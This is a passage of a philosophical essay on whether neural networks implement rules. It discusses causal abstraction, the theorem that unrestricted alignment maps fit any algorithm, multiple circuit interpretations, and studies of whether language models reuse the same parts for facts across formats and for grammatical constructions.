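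*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) suggests what a workable selection condition might look like. The study examined how models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuits for individual prompts fell into groups by prompt format. One relevant difference was whether the first part of the sentence named the recipient first or second. An attention head that helps supply the recipient's name received very different signals in the two cases.

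The order of the names is visible in the prompt, so it could serve as a selection condition. Researchers could predict that one mechanism operates when the recipient comes first and another when the recipient comes second, then test this on new sentences with other names and verbs. If a third mechanism appeared in some of those sentences, they would have to revise the condition and test it again on prompts they had not yet used.

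## The loosest views: behaviour alone, or any causal mapping

Without a selection condition, the context-varying view implies that almost any network with the right outputs has the rule. Some philosophers would accept that. On the behavioural view, a network has a rule if its behaviour reliably fits the rule, whatever happens inside the network. The mapping view adds the weak condition that some function must translate the network's internal states into the rule's terms, so that people can predict and control the network in those terms. Neither view requires the rule to be located in a particular part of the network.

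### Rules as patterns in behaviour

We normally say that a child can add once she gets sums right, including new ones, without examining her brain. Dispositional accounts treat beliefs in a similar way. To believe that the ice is thin is to be disposed to keep off it, to warn other people and to be surprised if it holds a truck, whatever brain state is responsible. A disposition also covers situations that never arise, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The behavioural view can therefore require more than a good test record. The image classifier that relied on a watermark never had a rule for recognising horses, because it would have failed on a picture of a horse without the watermark.

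The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) defended this kind of view in *Real Patterns*. Suppose a picture consists of thousands of black and white dots. We could describe it by listing the colour of every dot, but if the dots form stripes with a few strays, it is shorter to describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Dennett held that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the full list. He thought beliefs are real patterns in what people do, because they let us predict behaviour that we could never work out from the physics of the brain. By the same reasoning, a rule of grammar is real if it sums up a vast number of a network's outputs, even with some exceptions.

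Dennett had earlier given an example of a rule that no part of the system represents. A programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was fair, and useful to an opponent, but nothing in the program represented that rule. The early queen moves came from many parts that each did something else.

We can also learn more about a network's insides from reliable behaviour than Evans's small language suggests. A speaker could memorise all 100 of its sentences, but a network with a trillion weights could not store a list of the sums of every pair of whole numbers below ten billion. There are 10²⁰ such pairs, or a hundred million for each weight. A network that adds them all correctly must therefore use some of the same machinery for many different sums.

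This argument does not establish what the machinery is, or whether all the sums share it. Dennett accepted a related limit. Two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few, and he thought there might be no further fact about which is right. This position is consistent but gives little help to an engineer who wants to edit or retrain a network, because two networks with identical outputs can react differently to the same change.

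### Control without a location

The mapping view is useful for predicting and controlling a network. Suppose a researcher has a function that reads a network's activations as values of the rule's variables, and can also turn a desired change in a variable into a change in the activations. If the network always responds as the rule predicts, the researcher can work out what it would do if it took the subject of a sentence to be plural, and can make it do so. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt an account of causal explanation on which explaining a system consists mostly of finding what makes a difference to the outcome, answering what-if questions and making control possible, at least in principle.

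On this account, there is no obvious reason why the function should be simple or linear.

### Rocks and walls that compute

Suitable functions may be far too easy to find. In 1988 Putnam, who had helped popularize computational theories of mind, argued that every ordinary physical object implements every simple automaton, meaning a machine that moves through a fixed set of states. Take an automaton that goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can number its states in those minutes from 1 to 7. Now define A as "state 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "state 2, 4 or 6". The rock goes through the right sequence, and each of its states even causes the next. Putnam had once dismissed definitions of the form "either of these two states" as ad hoc, but here he used them to show how little a mapping proves.

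John Searle made a similar point in 1992, suggesting that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that such arguments treat each state of the computation as a single unstructured item and place very few constraints on the mapping.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also get counterfactuals right. The rock's mapping covers only the seven states that occurred, not what the rock would have done if it had started in B. But Chalmers saw that this requirement was still too weak, because an object with a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton that has no inputs. Each setting of the dial can stand for a different starting state. Automata with inputs and outputs are almost as easy to implement, since an object needs little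 more than the right outputs and a record of its inputs.

Chalmers therefore added a requirement about parts. The states of a computation usually have components, such as the bits in a computer's memory. Each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and these parts must affect one another as the components do, in every combination of values. Ten yes-or-no components have 1,024 combinations, and ten parts of a rock are extremely unlikely to interact correctly in all of them.

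Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's reply precise and uses interventions to test the counterfactuals. But it also lets researchers re-describe a network before dividing it into parts, so how much Chalmers's requirement rules out depends on which re-descriptions are allowed.

### A circuit with a missing variable

An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how much a re-description can change. In the circuit for the "same relation?" task, B1 is 1 if the first pair of objects matches, B2 is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output C is 1 (yes) if B1 and B2 are equal. A second circuit gives the same answers with different variables. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, and D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The output C copies D2, and no variable stands for "the second pair matches".

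A mapping can still recover that information, because the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal.

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 (the answer) | D1 equals D2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 1 | 1 | yes |
| matches | differs | 1 | 0 | no |
| differs | matches | 0 | 0 | yes |
| differs | differs | 0 | 1 | no |

The mapping matches D1 with B1 and "D1 equals D2" with B2. It loses no information, since anyone who knows B1 and B2 can work out D1 and D2.

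The mapping also passes intervention tests. Suppose the first pair matches and the second differs, so D1 is 1, D2 is 0 and the answer is no. According to the original circuit, changing B1 to 0 and leaving B2 alone should change the answer to yes. Changing only D1 to 0 leaves the answer at no, because C copies D2. It also makes D1 and D2 equal, so under the mapping the second pair now counts as matching. To change B1 alone, an experimenter must also set D2 to 1. The circuit then answers yes, as predicted, but only because D2 is the answer and the experimenter set it directly.

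Fixing B1 at 0 for all inputs takes more work. The experimenter has to hold D1 at 0 and give D2 a new function that returns 1 whenever the second pair differs. If the experimenter has also fixed B2, D2 must be a constant instead.

In its normal operation, the second circuit does not follow the original algorithm. D1 has no effect on the output, and D2 could be a table of 16 memorised answers, one for each input. To make the original circuit always treat the second pair as matching, an engineer would hold one variable, B2, constant. In the second circuit, the same change would mean rewriting 8 of the table's 16 entries. Evans distinguished a list from a structured theory in this way, but the mapping does not distinguish the two circuits.

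A linear map of D1 and D2 could not produce this result, because the mapping itself has to compare the two values.

### Any algorithm fits any successful network

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the problem is completely general. If a network meets five assumptions, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map makes the algorithm a correct abstraction of the network. The map must re-describe each layer without losing information and give each of the algorithm's variables its own part of the new description. The experimenter may set these parts only to values they take on some input, as in an interchange intervention, or to values that result from earlier swaps. The assumptions are:

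- Countable inputs. It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts and of all digital images of a given size.
- No lost information. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Reachable answers. For every layer and every possible answer, some set of activations in that layer makes the network give that answer.
- Enough room. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
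- Success. The network gives the right output for every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks. They prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited-precision activations almost certainly satisfies the second. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but rarely seems to in practice.

Evans's language illustrates the proof. Suppose a network has memorised the 100 sentences as a list, and we want to show that it implements the structured theory, with a variable for the predicate. Each sentence has its own activation state. We map each state to two coordinates, one for the predicate and one for everything else, chosen so that either coordinate alone identifies the whole sentence. The predicate coordinate for *Gb* is therefore a number unique to that sentence, and the map includes a table for looking up *G*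 from that number.

If we put the predicate coordinate of *Gb* into the state for *Fa*, we get a pair of coordinates that no sentence produces, so the map can match it with any unused activation state. The structured theory predicts the output "John is happy" for this pair, so we choose a state that makes the network produce that output. We can do the same for all 9,900 such mixed pairs. We cannot run out of states, because activations vary continuously and a small enough change to a state that clearly produces an answer doesn't change the answer. The full proof repeats this step layer by layer and allows for infinitely many inputs.

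Interchange interventions were supposed to detect a memorised list, but the list passes the test if the map is unrestricted. All the structure is then in the map, which contains the right answer to every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting.

The converse of the theorem also holds. The definition ties the algorithm's output to the network's output, so an algorithm can abstract a network only if the two give the same answers. A network that meets the first four assumptions can therefore be mapped to the algorithm exactly when it gives the same answers as the algorithm. For these networks, the mapping view adds nothing about the inside of the network. It also doesn't distinguish between Quine's two grammars, since a network that fits one of them implements both.

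### Matching networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it. They used reversible neural networks as flexible, non-linear alignment maps and compared them with linear maps.

Their most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm they knew. The task presents three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. Two algorithms solve it. And-Or-And checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then outputs yes if either check succeeds. And-Or checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then outputs yes if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same output, like Quine's grammars.

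The researchers trained some networks to carry the intermediate results of And-Or-And in their second layer. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy in that layer was perfect for And-Or-And and about 0.75 for And-Or. When they trained networks on And-Or instead, linear maps gave a perfect score for And-Or and about 0.65 for And-Or-And. The linear test identified the right algorithm both times. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first case, and both scored perfectly in the second.

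They also tested networks that could not do the task. On the "same relation?" task, where guessing would score about 50%, non-linear maps exceeded 80% on networks with random weights. For language models, the task was to name the recipient in unfinished sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with all four before they had any training. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, while the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

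These untrained models fail the success assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them. They can score well because interchange accuracy counts only runs in which the experimenter has swapped something. If a model that cannot do the task gives the right answer after every swap, the map must have supplied what the model lacked. Researchers could rule out such cases by requiring the network to succeed without swaps too, but this is the same as the behavioural requirement.

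Some unrestricted maps are hard to learn, however. One algorithm for the "same relation?" task carries the first object forward and works out everything else at the end. Non-linear maps scored about 50% for this algorithm. With 1.28 million training examples, the map did not exceed 55% even on those examples, although with only 1,000 it could memorise them and score over 99%. The network still contained the information, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. But in the last layer, the closest states that agreed on which pairs matched were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that disagreed were 0.015 apart, so the map had to magnify tiny differences.

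The perfect match with an untrained language model also broke down when the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, but the non-linear map still scored perfectly on the trained model. Requiring the map to work on new inputs therefore restores some of the content that the theorem removes.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if at least one translation makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, though they always state the claim relative to a class of permitted translations. They compare the theorem to results in control theory showing that any agent that performs well enough must contain some structure that models its surroundings. The proof could even provide a method for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm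 we like.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that some true claims of this kind explain nothing. Many people feel that the circuit with D1 and D2 does not really implement the original algorithm, and Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this feeling to our standards for good explanations. If we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour, in one system at one time, they find it hard to see what we could demand beyond a true claim. But we usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, want to know how it will change with further training, and have only a vague idea of what the task includes. An explanation then needs a mapping that fits how the system itself works.

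This division of labour is reasonable, but the control it offers is less impressive than it sounds. To follow the recipe, an engineer must already know what the algorithm would do after every swap, and then look for activations that produce it. Anyone who can set a network's activations freely can make it output "John is happy" without a theory of its grammar. Geiger, Harding and Icard also find it somewhat reassuring that the maps were hard to find, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that carries the first object forward, but for most of the others the same kind of map scored almost perfectly, sometimes on networks with random weights.

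The permissive definition also makes it hard to say that a network has broken a rule. Suppose a network answers the "same relation?" task correctly except for one pair of objects, which it treats as matching when they differ. We would naturally call this a mistake, but the network perfectly matches a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception, and by that algorithm its answer is correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits less well. They suggest preferring simpler algorithms, which may predict better. This is close to Dennett's trade-off between a short description and a few exceptions, so the mapping view ends up relying on the behavioural view's standard of correctness.

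### Forty-five thousand readings of one small network

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler operations give this result. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

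The researchers looked for circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking whether the rest still gave the right answers. They found 85 that always did. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

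Next they started from algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them. They tried only two and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm. These were quite ordinary mappings that assigned each variable to a set of neurons and read its value from their activations.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

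These counts probably exaggerate the problem for real models. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so each test rules out very little. Many of the circuits may also overlap and differ by a single unimportant connection. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of solutions fell, though the effect levelled off after four operations. A language model uses each of its parts for far more tasks, which may rule out more interpretations, but nobody has shown that only one remains.

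Several correct readings are not always a problem. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which make the same predictions from different basic quantities, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues consider a similarly practical view of networks, on which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. Multiple readings are a bigger problem for the strict localist. If 85 circuits are each sufficient for the rule, a researcher who finds one of them cannot yet call it the place where the network carries the rule. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve this, because a very different circuit may have only one more neuron.

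### When two interpretations are the same

Some of these thousands of readings may be the same interpretation in different words. To count the distinct ones, researchers need a test of when two interpretations are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

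This principle would be useless if any mapping were allowed. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under unrestricted mappings, every large enough network that solves a task and meets their other assumptions implements every algorithm for that task. All algorithms for the task would then have the same implementations among such networks, and sorting a list would be equivalent to counting its members. Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence relative to a chosen class of mappings, and their practical test measures only how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into another.

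The test, called Congruity, compares two networks without interpreting either of them. The researchers make variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Each round includes one such comparison for each network, and a comparison scores 1 if the network's own variant is at least as close. If *s* is the total score after *n* rounds,

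congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If the two networks work the same way, each network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, so *s*/*n* is about 1 and congruity is close to 1. If it is always closer, *s*/*n* is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour hardly distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also seems to measure how similar two different methods are.

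They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, for unclear reasons. To make the variants, the researchers had to know which parts of each model did not matter, so they relied on the circuits from the earlier studies. A high score also doesn't show which rule two networks share, so someone still has to interpret one of them.

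## Do networks reuse the same parts across contexts?

The distributed view requires one pattern to carry a rule in every context, while the context-varying view allows the mechanism to change. This difference matters less if trained networks normally reuse the same parts, because most of the rules that people attribute to them will then pass the stricter test, whereas few will if networks use different parts. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 offer evidence for both reuse and separate parts. The evidence for separate parts comes mostly from experiments on single facts, and the evidence for reuse comes mostly from experiments on grammar.

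### One fact in six formats

A database stores the capital of France once, and every query about it draws on that entry. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether language models work this way. They took 230 facts of five kinds, such as countries' capitals and the instruments musicians play, and asked for each fact in six formats. Three were generation tasks, in which the model had to produce the answer by continuing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question. The other three were discrimination tasks, in which it only had to recognise the answer by choosing the right option out of four, choosing the wrong option out of two, or judging whether a statement was true.

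Their first experiment followed a model called OLMo-3-7B through its training, using 105 saved copies. A fact "emerges" in a format at the first copy that gives the right answer with enough confidence, averaged over ten wordings. A format emerges when the model knows a quarter of the facts in it. If all the formats draw on one store, a fact that the model knows in one format should be available in another as soon as the model can handle that format. For a fact *f* and a format *t*, this means

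*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(*E*(*f*, any other format), *E*(*t*)),

where *E* is the point in training at which something emerges. The prediction failed for 47.9% of 1,031 fact-format pairs, and for 50.3% of pairs in a larger model with 32 billion weights.

This prediction is stricter than a shared store requires. When a format emerges, the model may still fail on three quarters of the facts when asked in that format. If its skill at multiple-choice questions improves gradually, facts it already knows will become available one after another, and those that become available late will count against a shared store. Recognising an answer also takes less knowledge than producing it. Someone who can pick Canberra out of four cities may be unable to name Australia's capital unprompted, though they have only one memory of it. The results fit this explanation about recognition, which Elhelo and colleagues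 also suggest. Excluding true-or-false questions, facts learned in a discrimination format carried over to other formats on time in 3–42% of cases, compared with 40–90% for facts learned in a generation format.

Elhelo and colleagues also split the variation in the log-probability the model gave the right answer into parts due to the fact, the format and the particular combination of the two. They argue that if the formats drew on a shared store, the combination would explain none of the variation. In the final model, the combination explained 23%, less than the 35% explained by the fact alone. But a combination effect can also arise from a single store, because a model that knows a fact very well will answer nearly perfectly in every format, so the formats can differ only on facts the model knows less well.

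### Parts that serve one fact in one format

The second experiment looked inside four models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Elhelo and colleagues replaced sentence completion with two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. For each fact in each format, they trained a mask, which is a selection of neurons and attention heads. The training minimized the sum of four penalties:

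*L* = *L*(necessity) + *L*(sufficiency) + *L*(specificity) + 10 × *L*(sparsity).

The necessity penalty is low if switching off the selected parts reduces the model to guessing. To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the subject's name with meaningless letters and restored only the selected parts to their original activations. The sufficiency penalty is low if the model then gives the right answer again. The specificity penalty is low if neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. The last penalty keeps the number of selected parts small.

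The search succeeded. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 29–89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy in other cases by at most 8%. Restoring the selected activations recovered 69–102% of the accuracy the model had lost without the name. In the largest model, accuracy on the target fell by 10–93%, and accuracy in other cases changed by at most 2%. The researchers tested on wordings they had not used to train the masks.

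Discrimination formats were harder to separate than generation formats. Elhelo and colleagues scored each format by averaging how far the target fell short of complete failure and how much the other cases changed, so 0 means perfect separation. Discrimination formats averaged 0.21 and generation formats 0.11.

Written reasoning partly bypassed the damage. In a test on landmarks with Gemma-2-9B, switching off the parts used for one question format cut accuracy in that format by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Switching off another format's parts cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for reasoned ones. A model that reasons can write down which country a landmark is in before choosing among the options, which turns a multiple-choice question into a generation task. A model may therefore use reasoning to recover a dangerous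 fact that was removed in only one format.

### What the search could miss

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models have separate encodings of a fact for different formats, "instead of drawing from a shared, task-invariant store". Their masks are better evidence for separate encodings than for the absence of a shared store. The search for masks penalizes including any part that matters to the same fact in two formats, so it would avoid a shared store even if there were one.

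The paper's controls rule out two simpler explanations. If the selected parts were general machinery for multiple-choice questions, switching them off would have damaged other facts in that format. If they were a shared store, it would have damaged the same fact in every format. The parts must therefore depend on both the fact and the format. Elhelo and colleagues add that any read-out route this specific already encodes which fact it reads out, so they think the distinction between storage and read-out does not affect their conclusion.

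Whether a neuron stores a fact or only passes it on matters to whether answers in different formats have a common cause. Suppose a neuron responds to France in multiple-choice questions and passes the capital from a shared store to the parts of the network that compare the options. Switching the neuron off would disrupt the answer to one question in one format, even though the neuron only identifies which fact to pass on and contains no information about Paris. Changing the fact in the shared store would still change the answer in every format.

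The sufficiency test does not rule this out. The restored activations may only identify France as the subject of the question, much as activating an entity cell makes a model answer about Obama. Shared parts elsewhere in the network may then produce "Paris". Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that parts outside a mask may contribute to the answer.

In another control, the researchers dropped their usual rule that a mask could not use parts taken by an earlier mask for the same fact. The masks still had few neurons in common. The average overlap, the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either mask, was 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random selections from the same layers. Because the specificity penalty still steered the search away from shared parts, an overlap about twelve times the chance level hints at a small shared core. The incomplete damage also hints at one. When accuracy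 fell by only 29%, parts outside the mask were still producing most of the right answers, and Elhelo and colleagues say that the specificity penalty can limit how far a mask suppresses its target.

It would be more decisive to search in the opposite direction, for parts whose removal disrupts a fact in five formats but leaves other facts intact, and then test whether removing them also disrupts that fact in the sixth. Researchers could also divide the wordings of a single format into two arbitrary groups and treat them as different formats. If the search finds separate parts for these groups too, the parts are redundant rather than specialized by format.

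### Rewording a question

Changing the wording within one format may be enough to change which neurons matter most. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, took facts with several wordings each and listed the neurons that contributed most to the answer under each wording. They then computed

consistency = (neurons on more than one list) / (neurons on any list).

A fact counted as inconsistent if this score fell below a cutoff. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of the facts were inconsistent under all three methods of listing neurons, with an average score of 0.03. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but even the consistent facts in this model averaged less than 0.2.

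Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the weights of the listed neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, erasing the neurons for one wording gave a score of 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the two scores were similar, at 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but it doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

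These results count against the network reusing a small fixed set of neurons, but less clearly against it reusing a fixed pattern across a whole layer. The most influential neurons can vary while the layer-wide pattern stays much the same, and ROME's edits, which change what a layer returns for a given subject, carried over to most rewordings. Chen and colleagues propose that attention selects different neurons for different queries. Without a condition specifying which wordings lead to which neurons, this proposal describes the variation without predicting it.

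### Backup routes

A model may also have several ways to answer a single prompt. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied 2,000 prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for a path, meaning a set of layers that must process the name before the model can answer "German", with every layer in the set needed.

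First they found the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing, by copying the name's state at that layer into all the later layers. They then built a path up to that layer, skipping as many layers as possible at each step. Skipped layers received their states from a run on another name, such as Bill Gates, so they could not contribute information about Merkel.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
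|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Most of Qwen's main paths are therefore non-contiguous, as the title describes, but only a third of LLaMA's are. Letting the search continue to the end of the model produced the alternative paths. In about a third of the prompts, the beginning of the main path could also be combined with the end of the alternative one.

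These figures show that the models can retrieve a fact in more than one way, but not that they normally do. To find an alternative path, the researchers gave the early layers the wrong name and fed the unprocessed right name to a later layer. In an ordinary run, earlier layers would already have processed the name. When the researchers instead gave the skipped layers the latest state of the right name, the alternative paths ended even later, at layers 17.73 and 20.87 on average, so their position depends partly on the experiment. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use these deeper layers in normal operation or they are remnants of training.

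Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that some attention heads take over a task only when the main ones fail. These backup heads do not explain how the network normally performs the task. To show that a second mechanism is in normal use, researchers need inputs on which it is active without any intervention and on which switching it off changes the answer. If a backup is idle in ordinary runs, the cases a rule covers can still share a common cause. However, backups make ablation harder to interpret, because a model that still works after losing a part may have relied on that part until then.

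### One fact in several languages

Multilingual models seem to have a shared store with faulty routes to and from it. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) examined wrong answers by tracking how highly a model ranked possible answers at each layer. In the middle-to-upper layers, the correct English answer often ranked first, but the model then gave a wrong answer in another language. The error appeared in the last layers, where the model switches to the language of the reply. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found the same failure, and also cases where the model never reached the correct English answer.

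In an example from *PolyFact* (2026), a model retrieved "London" but failed to produce the Spanish form, "Londres". Further training that rewarded consistency across languages moved the Spanish form ahead of the English one. Models can also fail earlier, when processing the input. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), which covers 17 languages, found that models answered more consistently when they were better at matching the names of people and places across languages.

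If Elhelo and colleagues' training test treated languages as formats, an answer of "Londres" would count as evidence against a shared store, even though the model had retrieved the fact. The rankings show that the English answer is available in a layer, but not that later layers use it. Elhelo and colleagues consider it largely an open question whether languages share the parameters that store facts.

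### Questions, clefts and relative clauses

The best evidence for reuse concerns a rule of grammar. In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" stands for the thing eaten, so nothing follows "ate". Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty place after "ate" a gap. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" is a different construction, called a cleft, but it also has a filler and a gap. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models handle seven such constructions in the same way. The models were Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, which is small by present standards.

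After "I know who the man liked", the model should expect a full stop, and after "I know that the man liked", it should expect an object such as "him". The researchers looked for a single direction in a layer that carries this difference. If **b** is the layer's state on the second sentence, **s** its state on the first and **a** the direction, the intervention changes **b** to

**b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**)**a**.

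This interchange intervention gives **b** the value that **s** has along **a**. If **a** encodes the filler, the model should now predict a full stop.

In one experiment, researchers trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. In sentences with one clause, it worked significantly better on the seventh construction than on two controls at every position. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other had no filler but required similar predictions after verbs with and without objects. The direction therefore did not have a general effect on grammar or on the prediction of full stops.

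Training on six constructions at once biases the search toward something they share, just as Elhelo and colleagues' search was biased toward separation. But the seventh construction did not influence the search, whereas Elhelo and colleagues included all their formats in the specificity penalty. Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time, which did not reward sharing, and many of these directions still transferred to other constructions.

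The reuse was uneven: mechanisms from frequent constructions tended to transfer well, and rare constructions tended to benefit. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions appear often enough in training for the network to develop robust mechanisms, which it then reuses for rarer constructions that are similar enough. Topicalization ("The bagel, I liked") is rare but unlike the others, and little transferred to it. Relative clauses were the most frequent construction, but their mechanism did not transfer widely. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models learn these constructions, still interprets the results as evidence for a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally.

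Directions also transferred less well between people and things ("who" and "what"), even within one construction, though standard accounts of the rule do not distinguish them. Directions trained on one-clause sentences worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences. Boguraev and colleagues ask how causally systematic a behaviour has to be before it counts as following a rule, and point out that human grammar may be just as uneven. They did not find a single pattern that works equally well everywhere, but their results are hard to explain if each construction has an unrelated mechanism. Their sentences came from templates that line up word by word, and they trained a separate direction for each position and layer.

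### Kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared 67 phenomena of English grammar in seven models. For each phenomenon, they took 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence and selected the 1% of units (single dimensions of the residual stream) that best distinguished the two. The selections were stable, with 63–95% of the units the same when they used different halves of the sentences. Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in Gemma.

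They then compared the selections for different phenomena. Random selections would overlap by about 1%.

| Selections compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two tests of determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books") | 68.91% |
| Two tests of subject-verb agreement | 40.29% |
| Two tests of pronoun agreement ("the girl saw herself") | 23.10% |
| Different kinds of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and other grammar | 6–8% |
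| Agreement in English and Russian (Gemma only) | 9.99% |
| Agreement in English and Chinese (Gemma only) | 2.22% |

Agreement thus seems to be a real category for these models, although one kind of agreement shares fewer than half of its units with another. No model had a unit that served all 67 phenomena. For subject-verb agreement, languages with similar grammar shared more units. The overlap ranged from 71.84% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between Tamil and Breton.

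The case for a common mechanism is weaker than it appears from the table. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs in correct sentences without breaking any grammatical rule, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. This is close to the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement, so part of the overlap between kinds of agreement may come from a general response to odd sentences. The researchers also did not test whether switching off only the shared units made every kind of agreement fail. On the other hand, the dimensions of the residual stream have no special status, so two languages could share a direction even if they shared few units. The researchers acknowledge that their method could miss structure spread over many dimensions.

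### The same heads with different outputs

Whether a network reuses its parts can also depend on what counts as a part. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) showed four models examples of seven relations between words, including opposites, plurals and past tenses. They used open-ended questions in English and in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They then added up the outputs of the attention heads that most affected the answers to get a "function vector".

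For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. Yet when the researchers copied activations from one format into the other, the same heads mattered. The model therefore reuses its parts if we count components, but mostly does not if we require a fixed direction. The vectors may still share a weak signal, since nearly perpendicular vectors can have a small part in common.

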